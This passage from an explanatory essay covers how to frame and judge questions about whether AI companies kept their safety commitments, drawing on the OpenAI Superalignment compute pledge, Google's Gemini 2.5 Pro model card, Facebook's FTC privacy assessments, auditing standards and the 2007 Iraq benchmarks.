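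### Points for nothing, and words defined late

The highest average for any commitment, 92%, was for watermarks and other marks of origin. It was that high partly because half of the 16 companies had no model that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave them full credit by default. Anthropic, for example, got all four points this way.

A promise to watermark all one's images is *vacuously* true of a company that makes no images, but that is worthless as evidence of good conduct, and counting it distorts comparisons. A company that had no such model and ignored all its promises would have received four points out of 30, which is what Apple got. Leaving out the 32 points that the eight companies received this way, and the 32 decisions behind them, would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%. The asker can avoid the problem by writing the trigger into the question ("If the company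 offers the public a model that generates images, does it...") and recording that the question doesn't apply when the trigger is absent.

Some indicators have a similar weakness even though they apply to every company. All 16 companies got a point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would presumably do anyway to attract customers. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US government. Before settling on an indicator, the asker can imagine a company that forgot its promise the day after making it. If that company would probably pass, the indicator needs a higher threshold.

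The other flaw is that the researchers developed their definitions step by step while scoring, as disagreements came up. They took their indicators from the White House text, which doesn't define "empower". They decided that a company empowers its trust and safety team if it explicitly identifies the team and if its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. This definition is sensible, though the clairvoyant would still have to ask what "adequate" means. But the researchers had seen much of the evidence by the time they settled such definitions, and a slightly different one would have changed the results. If having a named team had been enough, more than two companies would probably have passed.

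Nothing suggests that Wang and colleagues bent the definition to favour anyone, and they published a justification for each of the 480 scores, so a reader who prefers another definition can apply it. They also had to define terms that the White House had left undefined. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Someone assessing a vague promise can reduce the problem by drafting definitions, testing them on two or three companies that won't be in the final comparison, and finalizing them before looking at the rest.

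### Safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also found a good deal of vagueness in the safety frameworks that companies wrote themselves, although these are longer than the White House list and most were written later. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best of the twelve answers to each criterion would have scored 51%.

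These scores are not a direct measure of clarity. A framework also loses marks for lacking a chief risk officer or an internal audit, and a company could state very clearly that it has neither. The figures have also aged, since Anthropic replaced the policy in question in February 2026. For an asker, the researchers' comments on wording are more useful than the totals. They conclude that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether companies have kept them, and the weaknesses they describe correspond closely to the parts of a question:

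- **Action:** Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company can't break a promise that it may consider something.
- **Actor:** It is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.
- **Threshold:** Companies describe the risks they will not accept as "severe", or those they will as "acceptable", without saying how anyone would measure them.
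- **Comparison point:** Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if all of them become more careless together, none of them breaks its word.

Some frameworks contain better wording. Naver, a South Korean technology company, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Given a definition of performance, the clairvoyant could say whether Naver had kept this commitment. Stelling and colleagues also mention that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a *model card*, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's abilities, limits and tests. Outsiders could see that the card was missing even if they knew nothing about xAI's internal affairs.

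Vague wording may now have legal consequences too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### A fifth of which computing power?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) opened with a promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips. Few promises by AI companies have included such a definite number, but nobody outside OpenAI could have said how much computing power the team was due.

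It is unclear who was to receive the compute. "This effort" appears to mean the new team, but further down, the company promised the compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. On the second wording, compute used by any of those teams might count.

The larger difficulty is what the 20% is measured against. "Secured to date" fixes the stock of compute at its July 2023 level, while OpenAI's actual compute was bound to grow. "20% over four years" could mean that the team would have a fifth of the original chips for all four years, or that it would get a fifth of one year's computing time on those chips, spread over the four years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI's compute equalled the original stock in the first year and then grew 2.5-fold each year. By the fourth year it would be 2.5 ×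 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6 times the original. Under the second reading, an equal yearly instalment would be 5% of the original stock, which by then would be 5% / 15.6, or about 0.3% of the company's compute.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of OpenAI's compute in year one | In year four | Over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 5% of the original stock each year | 5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
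| Fixed budget, 1% of the original stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 20% of the original stock every year | 20% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 20% of all the compute OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last reading requires about 25 times as much compute as the first. The words "secured to date" should rule it out, but people tend to omit them when retelling the story. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes the pledge accurately in the article but leaves those words out of the headline. The other shares depend on the invented growth rate and would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

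One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. About half a dozen anonymous sources said the team never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

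If those accounts are right, OpenAI broke its promise on most readings. But the second row of the table allows 1% or 2% in the first year. If compute for other teams also counts, OpenAI has until July 2027 to make up the difference, and nobody can yet say that it has failed. Few people are likely to have understood the pledge this way in 2023, but the wording permits it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, found similar gaps in OpenAI's safety standards, which repeat the 20% figure without defining how to measure compute, what period the figure covers, or how anyone could verify it.

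An asker could have closed most of these gaps in July 2023 with one question: "By 5 July 2024, will the Superalignment team have used at least 5% of the chip-hours that OpenAI's chips installed on 5 July 2023 could supply in a year?" This question uses the less demanding of the two natural readings, so a "no" would be hard to dispute. It can also be decided after one year instead of four. If OpenAI had objected that it meant something else, it would have had to say what it meant while the team still existed.

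### When is a model released?

Google's dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about the wording of a promise in the White House list to provide reports "for all new significant model public releases". The wording gives no date, though most readers would assume that a report is due on release.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model and labelling it "experimental". Within days, anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app, but Google had not published a model card. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. Doshi said that Google releases such models in a limited way to get feedback before a full launch, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Doshi also said Google had already tested the model for safety.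 Google published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one later that month, and declared the model generally available in June.

Whether Google was late depends on what counts as a release and whether the promise set a deadline. If release means the day the public could first use the model, the card came about three weeks late. If it means general availability, the card came two months early. If the promise has no deadline, the card couldn't have been late. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the launch, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them.

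Google's reading has some merit, because developers change experimental models often, and a detailed report on a version that lasts a few weeks may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. But people can misuse a model as soon as they can use it, even if it is labelled experimental. The company also chooses the label, so a promise that applies only to full releases lets the company decide when the promise takes effect.

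The remedy is to tie the deadline to an event that the company can't rename. For example, the question could be "By the end of the first day on which members of the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro without a personal invitation, had Google published the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities?" The answer is no, and Google's explanation about experimental releases, however reasonable, doesn't change it. Someone who accepts the explanation in principle can allow for it in the question beforehand, for example by giving the company 14 days to publish results for any model it labels experimental. The answer would still be no, because Google took about three weeks to publish the first model card.

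## Choosing the evidence that would settle the question

A clear question can still get a worthless "yes" if the asker accepts evidence that the company could have produced without keeping its promise. Useful evidence would probably look different, or be missing, if the company had broken its promise. To find it, the asker can imagine one company that kept the promise and another that broke it, and work out what each could show.

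### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the company kept its promise, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company broke it. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. To update a belief, the asker turns it into odds and multiplies by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability if kept / probability if broken)

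Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that the invented company kept its promise of external testing. The company then publishes a blog post announcing that outsiders tested the model. A company that kept the promise would publish such a post with probability 0.95. One that broke it might do so with probability 0.70, since it can usually find something to call outside testing. The post therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, which raises the outsider's belief to only about 58%.

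Suppose that the outside tester publishes a dated statement naming the version it tested. If the company kept its promise, the probability of this is 0.80 rather than higher, because some testers are slow or have signed contracts that forbid it. If the company broke its promise, the probability is 0.05, because the tester would have to lie or make a mistake. The statement is therefore 16 times as likely if the company kept its promise, which raises the belief that it did to about 94%.

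| Evidence | Probability if kept | Probability if broken | Likelihood ratio | Belief if it appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company blog post | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 58% | 14% |
| Dated statement by the tester | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% | 17% |

The last column shows that a missing blog post is much more informative than a published one. Nearly every company that kept its promise would have published one, so a missing post suggests that the company broke its promise.

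These probabilities are invented, but changing them shows which one matters more. If companies that broke their promise could get such a statement from a tester 20% of the time instead of 5%, the belief would rise only to 80%, not 94%. If companies that kept their promise could get one every time instead of 80% of the time, the belief would rise to 95%. Evidence is convincing mainly because a company that broke its promise would struggle to produce it, so effort is best spent on finding evidence of that kind.

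Adding more weak evidence seldom helps. Nine independent blog posts would together be about as strong evidence as the tester's statement, but posts from one press office aren't independent. If the first is misleading, the rest probably are too.

People who disagree about a company can still agree on a likelihood ratio. A sceptic who starts at 10% would reach 13% after the blog post and 64% after the tester's statement. The sceptic and the outsider end up with different beliefs, but both can see beforehand that the tester's statement is more worth asking for.

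### From the company's word to direct access

Evidence usually gets harder to fake, and more expensive, as the asker depends less on what the company chooses to show:

| Kind of evidence | For the invented company | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's assertion | A blog post about outside testing | Almost nothing | A company that broke its promise can write the same post |
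| The company's documents | Its contract with the tester | A few hours to find them and remove secrets | A contract shows what the company planned, and the company chooses which documents to hand over |
| Records open to inspection | Logs of when the tester used the model, from which a reviewer picks samples | Days or weeks of the reviewer's time | Records can be incomplete, or cover a different version |
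| Outside tests | The tester's own dated statement and results | Weeks of skilled work, and access to the model | The tester may want to be hired again, may have had too little time, or may get an inconclusive result, as Anthropic has with some of its own tests |
| Direct access | A reviewer who can search the company's systems and question any employee | Months of work, and a security risk for the company | Reviewers find only what they look for, and may grow friendly with the staff |

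Tests can reveal failures that documents don't show. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert on two ways to check that a company requires strong passwords: reading its password policy, and trying to open an account with a weak password. A company that wrote a good policy but ignored it would pass the first check and fail the second.

Evidence about AI systems is often hard to access. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), a US government agency's summary of public comments it received, lists lack of access to parts of AI systems among the chief barriers to accountability.

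The evidence that is hardest to get isn't always necessary. A web browser was enough to see that xAI's Grok 4 had no model card. A company's statement can also be strong evidence when it goes against the company's interest. When Inflection told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system, there was little need to inspect its servers, because a company that had one would be unlikely to deny it. The asker should look for the most easily obtained evidence that a company in breach could rarely supply.

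### What auditors require before they start

Auditors have to settle similar matters before they accept a job. The main international standard for checking claims other than past financial results is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It is general enough to cover a claim about testing an AI model. (A newer standard covers sustainability reports for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025).)

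Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must decide beforehand whether the criteria for judging the claim are suitable, which means they need five characteristics:

| Characteristic | Meaning | For the question about ten days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended readers make decisions | A customer choosing a model cares whether outsiders tested it, and cares less about the size of the safety team |
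| Completeness | The criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | They have to cover which version the outsiders tested |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Two judges would count the same number of days, because a note defines a working day |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias | The asker didn't choose ten days after hearing that the company had managed nine |
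| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the result | A customer can follow it without a lawyer |

The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. An auditor would therefore have to reject many AI companies' promises as currently worded. The auditor may instead examine a part of the subject that has suitable criteria, but may then have to make clear that the report doesn't cover the whole subject. This is much like deriving a narrow indicator from a broad commitment.

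The other conditions also help an asker. The intended readers must be able to see the criteria, and the auditor must expect to get the evidence. If the client restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion, the auditor must normally refuse the job. Another rule guards against reframing. Once work has begun, the auditor may not agree to change its terms without a reasonable justification, and may not ignore evidence gathered before the change.

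Auditors must also obtain evidence that is *sufficient* in quantity and *appropriate* in quality. A hundred blog posts might be plentiful but poor evidence, while one day of perfect access logs would be good evidence but not enough to establish ten days of testing. Under the standard, auditors ordinarily expect evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive, so anyone who demands proof is asking for more than auditors do.

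How sure the auditor has to be depends on the type of job. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as "The institute tested the released version for at least ten working days." The auditor also has to examine the company's relevant internal controls and use more than interviews to find out whether they exist in practice. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything has come up that suggests the claim is materially wrong. Instead of examining the company's controls, the auditor can just consider how the company prepared its claim.

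Readers can easily mistake "we found no sign of a problem" for "there was no problem". An asker who plans to accept an auditor's report should therefore specify the level of assurance in the answer criteria.

### The assessments of Facebook

Facebook's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows that an expensive outside review can be weak evidence. The FTC had charged Facebook with telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. The resulting 2012 order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said auditors would make sure the company kept the commitments in its privacy policy.

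Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that the first assessment had taken 13 people 15 weeks on site, with more than 65 meetings. But PwC was checking something narrower than the FTC official had described. It carried out an *attestation*, in which somebody other than the auditor measures the conduct against the criteria and the auditor gives an opinion on the result. Here Facebook's managers had stated that the company had a privacy programme "based on Company-specific criteria" and that its controls worked. By 2015, according to Facebook (2015), the programme consisted of nine such assertions supported by 61 controls.

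PwC tested the controls by questioning staff, observing and inspecting. It concluded in 2013, 2015 and 2017 that they were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes the third report's opinion, which ends "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". Gray, a fellow at a Stanford law centre, calls this kind of reasoning circular and repeats a security expert's comparison with a high-jumper who designs the bar. The comparison is a little harsh, since PwC did test whether Facebook met the standard, although Facebook had largely set that standard itself.

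During this period, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran a Facebook survey app that about 270,000 people used. The app also collected data about their friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica received information on as many as 87 million users. EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the assessments through a freedom of information request, points out that the 2015 report covers the time when Kogan collected the data. The 2017 report covers the time when Facebook learned of the transfer. EPIC also found no mention in the assessments of Facebook's arrangements to give at least 60 device makers access to users' data, although the FTC had redacted large parts of the reports before releasing them.

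The 2015 and 2017 reports both correctly recorded that Facebook required app developers to agree to its policies. But a developer who means to misuse data can agree to a policy as easily as an honest one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. More thorough testing would only have confirmed that developers had agreed. A better criterion would have required evidence of what data developers took and what they did with it. The Department of Justice alleged in its 2019 complaint that Facebook had private arrangements that let dozens of developers keep collecting data about users' friends after April 2015, in some cases until June 2018. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

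The assessments also had a gap in scope, which auditors would call incomplete criteria. After the 2015 report, the FTC asked whether PwC had looked at the companies Facebook had bought. PwC replied that it had left out any that still operated independently, though it had tested Facebook's controls where those companies used them. The FTC asked much the same question in 2017 and, according to EPIC, accepted the reassuring answers without further inquiry.

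PwC eventually reached a different conclusion. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, the firm reported in June 2019 that it couldn't finish its assessment, but that if it had, it would have found the controls not effective enough. It criticised, among other things, how Facebook handled misuse of data by outsiders. So the arrangement could produce a negative finding, but this one came more than a year after the scandal became public, when the FTC was already investigating and a report was no longer needed to alert people to the problem.

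Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) allows the FTC to approve or reject the assessor and prohibits findings that rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. The assessor must also list the specific evidence examined and explain why it is sufficient to justify the findings. People without legal powers can include that last requirement in their own criteria for an answer. Under it, PwC would have had to explain why a developer's agreement to a policy was evidence that users' data was safe.

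The first assessment under the new order did find substantial "gaps and weaknesses", as MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports. But this is a single case, and the assessor was new and the company was under heavy scrutiny, so the new rules may not fully explain the finding. The rules also didn't end the dispute. The FTC later accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of violating the new order, partly over app developers' access to data, according to Courthouse News.

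### Evidence that a company can't publish

Some evidence should stay secret. The companies that signed the White House list promised to protect their unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. A full description of the protections would help the thief. Wang and colleagues found so little public evidence on this commitment that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (They also give the average as 22.9%, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and the best scored two points out of three.) They accept that complete openness would be dangerous. But for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably reveal more than they do.

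Secrecy is also convenient for a company with something to hide. In 2013 Facebook gave the FTC a complete assessment and a redacted one for the public. It justified every redaction by saying that hackers could exploit the details and competitors could copy them. Both concerns are reasonable, but a reader can't tell which passages they apply to. In the letters from 2015 and 2017 that the FTC later released, most gaps carry the code of a legal exemption, which is slightly better, although the same few codes appear almost everywhere. The redactions in the assessment that MLex obtained were so heavy that they hid even a count of documents, which would be of little use to a hacker.

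If the evidence is secret, the asker can agree on a substitute before anyone knows what the evidence shows. One option is a named reviewer who reads the secret material and answers the exact question in public. The criteria should specify who the reviewer is, what they may see, and that they will publish their answer whatever it is. If the company can block a "no", a missing answer could mean either that the reviewer found a breach or that the review never happened.

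A reviewer's word is weaker than evidence that anyone can check, but it can still be useful. Suppose a reviewer would publish a "yes" with probability 0.80 if the company kept its promise and 0.15 if it broke it, since reviewers can be careless or too trusting. A "yes" would then raise a 50% belief that the company kept its promise to 84%, compared with 58% for the blog post. But the reviewer has to use the access. The FTC had PwC's complete reports and the power to ask for more, yet the public learned about Cambridge Analytica from other sources.

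Another option is a redacted report with a separate reason for each redaction, such as "names of two employees" or "a weakness that we expect to fix by 1 March". The criteria should list the facts that the company must not redact. For the invented company, these would be the tester's name, the dates, the model version and the conclusion. If the company redacts any of these, it has not supplied the evidence, however good its reason.

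A company that won't accept any substitute may have a legitimate worry about a particular reviewer, in which case the asker can offer another. But if the company objects only after the review, the asker can't tell whether it dislikes the reviewer or the result.

### Does public evidence measure only disclosure?

Critics can object that published evidence shows how much companies disclose but little about what they do. A careful company with a small communications team might look worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. Wang and colleagues, whose scores have this weakness, defend them by arguing that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. That makes the scores a fair test of openness, but they still don't measure conduct.

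How strongly a company's silence suggests that it hasn't kept a commitment depends on the commitment. A company that pays outsiders to report weaknesses in its models has to tell them about the programme, or nobody will send reports. Suppose that only 5% of companies with such a programme publish nothing about it, compared with 95% of companies without one. Silence then lowers a 50% belief that a company has the programme to 5%, so public evidence is nearly as good as an inspection. But a company has good reason to keep quiet about a programme to catch thieves among its own staff. If 60% of companies with one publish nothing about it, silence lowers the same 50% belief only to 39%. Scoring silence as "no" in both cases would treat the weak evidence in the second as if it were strong.

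The asker can make silence more informative by sending the company the criteria and offering a confidential review. Companies that have the programme then have less reason to stay silent. If only 20% of them still stayed silent, compared with 95% of companies without the programme, silence would lower a 50% belief that the company has it to 17%. This is a practical advantage of asking a company directly instead of searching its website.

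Publication can also make conduct look better than it is. Facebook could show a written programme, dozens of controls and three favourable opinions while, according to the government's complaint, developers were still collecting data that users had tried to restrict. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it, and say what they would have done anyway. Such reports would give outsiders more information, but they would still be the company's own assertions unless they included details that others could confirm, such as who tested which model and when.

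## Setting the possible verdicts and choosing the judge

The asker should decide before the reply arrives which verdicts are possible and who will choose among them, because someone has to judge what the evidence shows, and the available verdicts can change the result. Suppose an outside institute tested the invented company's released version for eight working days instead of ten. A judge who can only choose between "kept" and "broken" has to say "broken", but one who can also say "good progress" will probably choose that.

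### Six verdicts

Most outcomes fit one of these:

| Verdict | When it applies | For the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The evidence shows every element of the question | The tester's statement names the released version and gives at least ten working days, all before the launch |
| Partly kept | The result falls in a range that the criteria describe | Five to nine working days, with everything else in order |
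| Broken | The evidence shows that an element failed, and "partly kept" doesn't apply | Two working days |
| Justified refusal | The company withholds evidence for a reason that the criteria allow, and shows that the reason is real | A contract older than the promise forbids the company to identify the tester |
| No answer | The deadline passes and no other verdict applies | A blog post about "extensive outside testing", or silence |
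| Not yet triggered | The event that brings the promise into force hasn't happened | The company has launched no new model |

The judge should check the trigger first, so that a company that has launched nothing doesn't collect credit for a promise about launches.

"Partly kept" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because nearly any conduct can be said to partly fulfill a promise. For example, a company that promised external testing could claim this verdict after two days with a contractor. The asker can limit the verdict to a stated range, as in the table, or leave it out. "Justified refusal" also needs a limit. If any contract could excuse a company, the company could sign one with every tester, so the contract has to have been signed before the promise was made. A company that can show its evidence to a reviewer in confidence doesn't need this verdict.

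Anyone who plans to combine the verdicts into a percentage also has to choose the denominator beforehand, because otherwise a company and its critics can each quote the figure that suits them. Suppose the company made 20 promises. The judge finds that six were kept, two partly kept and two broken, while four have not yet been triggered. The company justifiably refused to answer about one and gave no answer about the other five. It has then kept 30% of all 20 promises, 38% of the 16 in force, 60% of the 10 where the judge could establish what it did, and 75% of the eight that were either fully kept or broken.

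### The default verdict and the burden of proof

For most questions, the default verdict should be "no answer". The company should have to prove "kept", because it made the promise and has the records, so it can usually show that it kept its word far more easily than an outsider can find out whether it did. An asker who claims "broken" is making an accusation and should have evidence for it too.

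The asker could require at least a 90% belief that the company kept its promise for a verdict of "kept", and at most 10% for "broken", with "no answer" in between. In the earlier example, an outsider who started at 50% reached 58% after the company's blog post and 94% after the tester's dated statement, and fell to 17% if the statement never appeared. Only the tester's statement would lead to a verdict other than "no answer". With a single dividing line at 50%, the blog post would have been enough for "kept", and a missing statement would have been enough for "broken", even if the tester was just slow.

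The right thresholds depend on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose a customer would lose ten times as much by relying on a false "kept" as by having no verdict. If p is the probability that the company kept its promise, saying "kept" is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 1, so p has to be above 90%. For a journalist who may have to defend a story in court, a false "broken" could be the worse mistake.

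This arrangement lets a company that broke its promise avoid the worst verdict by saying nothing. Where silence is strong evidence of a broken promise, as with a promise to run a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses, the criteria can prevent this by making "broken" the default verdict. The asker should state this default in the letter that contains the question, so that the company knows how the judge will interpret its silence.

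Before a civil trial in an American federal court, each side can put written questions to the other. Rule 37(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure provides that an evasive or incomplete answer "must be treated as a failure to disclose, answer, or respond". The consequences are mild at first. According to a table of remedies from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the court can order a full answer, and the side that loses the argument over the order pays the legal fees, unless its position was substantially justified or payment would be unjust. A party that complains about an adequate answer therefore also risks having to pay.

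The rule applies only to requests for such orders. Another part of Rule 37 allows much heavier penalties, which can end a case, when a party fails to respond. Courts have disagreed about whether an evasive answer counts as a failure to respond under that part. Michael Berman, writing for EDRM, an electronic evidence organisation, describes a 2024 decision in which a federal court in Maryland took a "middle-of-the-road approach". An asker can make a similar distinction by giving an evasive reply the same verdict as silence, "no answer", without treating evasion alone as proof that the company broke its promise.

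Careful readers often disagree about what is evasive, so the judge should mainly use the word "incomplete" and name the part of the question that is missing from the answer.

### Eighteen benchmarks on two scales

In May 2007 the US Congress passed a law that funded the war in Iraq and listed 18 benchmarks for the Iraqi government, such as enacting a law to share oil revenue fairly and providing three brigades for operations in Baghdad. The benchmarks came from commitments that the Iraqi government had begun to make in June 2006. Congress made $1.5 billion in economic aid depend on progress, though the president could waive the condition.

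Congress asked two institutions to judge Iraq against the benchmarks but set them different questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had to report whether Iraq had met each benchmark. The White House had to report, in July and again in September, whether Iraq was making satisfactory progress towards each one.

GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) found that, as of 30 August, Iraq had met three benchmarks, partially met four and not met 11. Seven weeks earlier, President Bush had announced satisfactory progress in eight areas, WUNC (2007) reported. The White House rated six others unsatisfactory and two mixed, and did not rate the remaining two. By September it had raised the number of satisfactory ratings to nine, according to its *Statement on the Iraq Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007).

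Three out of 18 and eight out of 18 sound like a serious disagreement about Iraq. But Katzman (2008), in *Iraq*, a report for Congress, set the ratings side by side, and a count of the pairs shows that the judges hardly disagreed at all:

| GAO, August 2007 | White House, July 2007: satisfactory | Unsatisfactory or mixed | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partially met | 4 | 0 | 0 |
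| Not met | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The White House was satisfied with every benchmark that GAO rated met or partially met, and with only one that GAO rated unmet. If GAO had counted "partially met" as a yes, its total would have risen from three to seven, against the White House's eight. Nearly all of the gap came from the judges' different thresholds for a yes.

The one exception also came from the scale. The benchmark required Iraq to form a committee to review the constitution and then complete the review. Iraq had formed the committee, but the committee had not finished its work, parliament had not voted and there had been no referendum, so GAO rated the benchmark unmet. The White House's *Initial Iraq Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007) had defined satisfactory progress as a "positive trajectory" since January towards success in the near term. The State Department cited this definition when it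 told GAO that it stood by the favourable rating. In January 2008 Katzman recorded no progress on the review since the main reports.

A trend can also improve while the promised thing is still missing. In July the White House gave an unsatisfactory rating to reform of the rules that kept former members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party out of public jobs. It changed the rating to satisfactory in September, after Iraq's leaders had signed an accord that included consensus on a draft law, but parliament didn't pass a law until January 2008.

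The White House was also judging its own strategy, and for every benchmark it rated unsatisfactory, the law required it to describe any changes to that strategy. This gave it a reason to be generous. But any generosity in July probably mattered much less than the question Congress had asked, because the two judges gave the same yes-or-no result on 17 of the 18 benchmarks if "partially met" counts as a yes.

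The two unrated benchmarks were an amnesty law and a programme to disarm militias. The White House reported that the conditions for them didn't exist yet, which is close to "not yet triggered". But Congress hadn't written any such condition into the benchmarks, and GAO rated both unmet. A company that wants to be excused until certain conditions exist should state those conditions in its promise.

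By September the White House had also begun to reframe the benchmarks. Its July report had assessed Iraq's performance on them "rather than the effects being generated". In the September statement, the White House conceded that key laws had not passed but argued that Iraq was already achieving their effects, for example by sharing oil revenue among the provinces without an oil law. That may have been true, and Congress may have cared more about the effects than the laws, but it was still a new standard.

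Progress ratings are useful because laws take time, and a legislator deciding whether to keep funding a policy wants to know whether it is making progress. GAO recommended that future reports specify which step each draft law had reached. An asker could similarly record whether the invented company has signed a contract with a tester, started the tests, finished them or published the results, which would show progress without rating an unfinished promise as satisfactory.

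GAO's middle category, "partially met", was uneven. GAO defined its verdicts separately for each benchmark and allowed this one for only 14 of them. The benchmark on safe havens for outlaws counted as partially met if Iraqi policy prohibited them but some existed, so a policy alone was enough. The benchmark on brigades counted as partially met if some of the units were trained and ready. The Defense Department reported that five of 19 units had performed well, but the definition would also have covered one unit or 18. Because GAO published the definitions, readers can discount these verdicts if they wish.

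### Two scorers

Even with a fixed scale, two people can read the same evidence differently. The simplest check is to have them score it separately and compare their scores before discussing them. Wang and colleagues did this for the 480 yes-or-no decisions in their study of the White House's AI commitments, and each scorer gave a source and a quotation for every score. The two agreed on 363 decisions, or 75.6%.

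Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each scorer said yes 53% of the time, the share of yeses in the final scores. Two people answering yes at random at that rate would both say yes in 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both say no in 22% (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree about 50% of the time. Kappa is then (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, which means the scorers achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Wang and colleagues describe the 75.6% as "substantial agreement", but by a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" and only a kappa above 0.6 is "substantial".

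The raw percentage is even more misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Two people who say yes at random 95% of the time agree on more than 90% of cases, but their kappa is zero.

A kappa of 0.51 is a reason to distrust close rankings. The two scorers disagreed on 117 decisions, or about seven of the 30 for each company. OpenAI finished with 25 points, Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. If two companies each have seven disputed decisions and a coin toss settles each one, a company that is one point ahead on the undisputed decisions will be tied or overtaken about 40% of the time, and a company three points ahead about 9% of the time. OpenAI's 21-point lead over Apple is too large to be lost this way.

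The whole team discussed each disagreement, which should work better than settling it at random. But two scorers can agree and both be wrong, and kappa can't detect that. Wang and colleagues also sort the companies into three groups, with four at the top, 11 in the middle and Apple at the bottom. The data support these groups better than an exact order, although even here Microsoft is only two points above Amazon and Meta.

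When scorers disagree, their written reasons can reveal an ambiguous word in the criteria. For example, one scorer might quote a company's page about its ethics team, and the other might reply that the page never mentions trust and safety. If they are scoring a practice company, they can still fix the wording. With only one company and one question there is nothing to calculate, but two judges can record their verdicts separately, and the criteria can name a third person to decide if the verdicts differ.

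### The company's right of reply

Before publishing a verdict, the judge should send the company a draft with the reasons. GAO did this with the State and Defense Departments, which were closely involved in Iraq. After Defense supplied more information about the Iraqi brigades and about operations in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, GAO raised two ratings from "not met" to "partially met". Without those changes, three ratings would have been "met", two "partially met" and 13 "not met".

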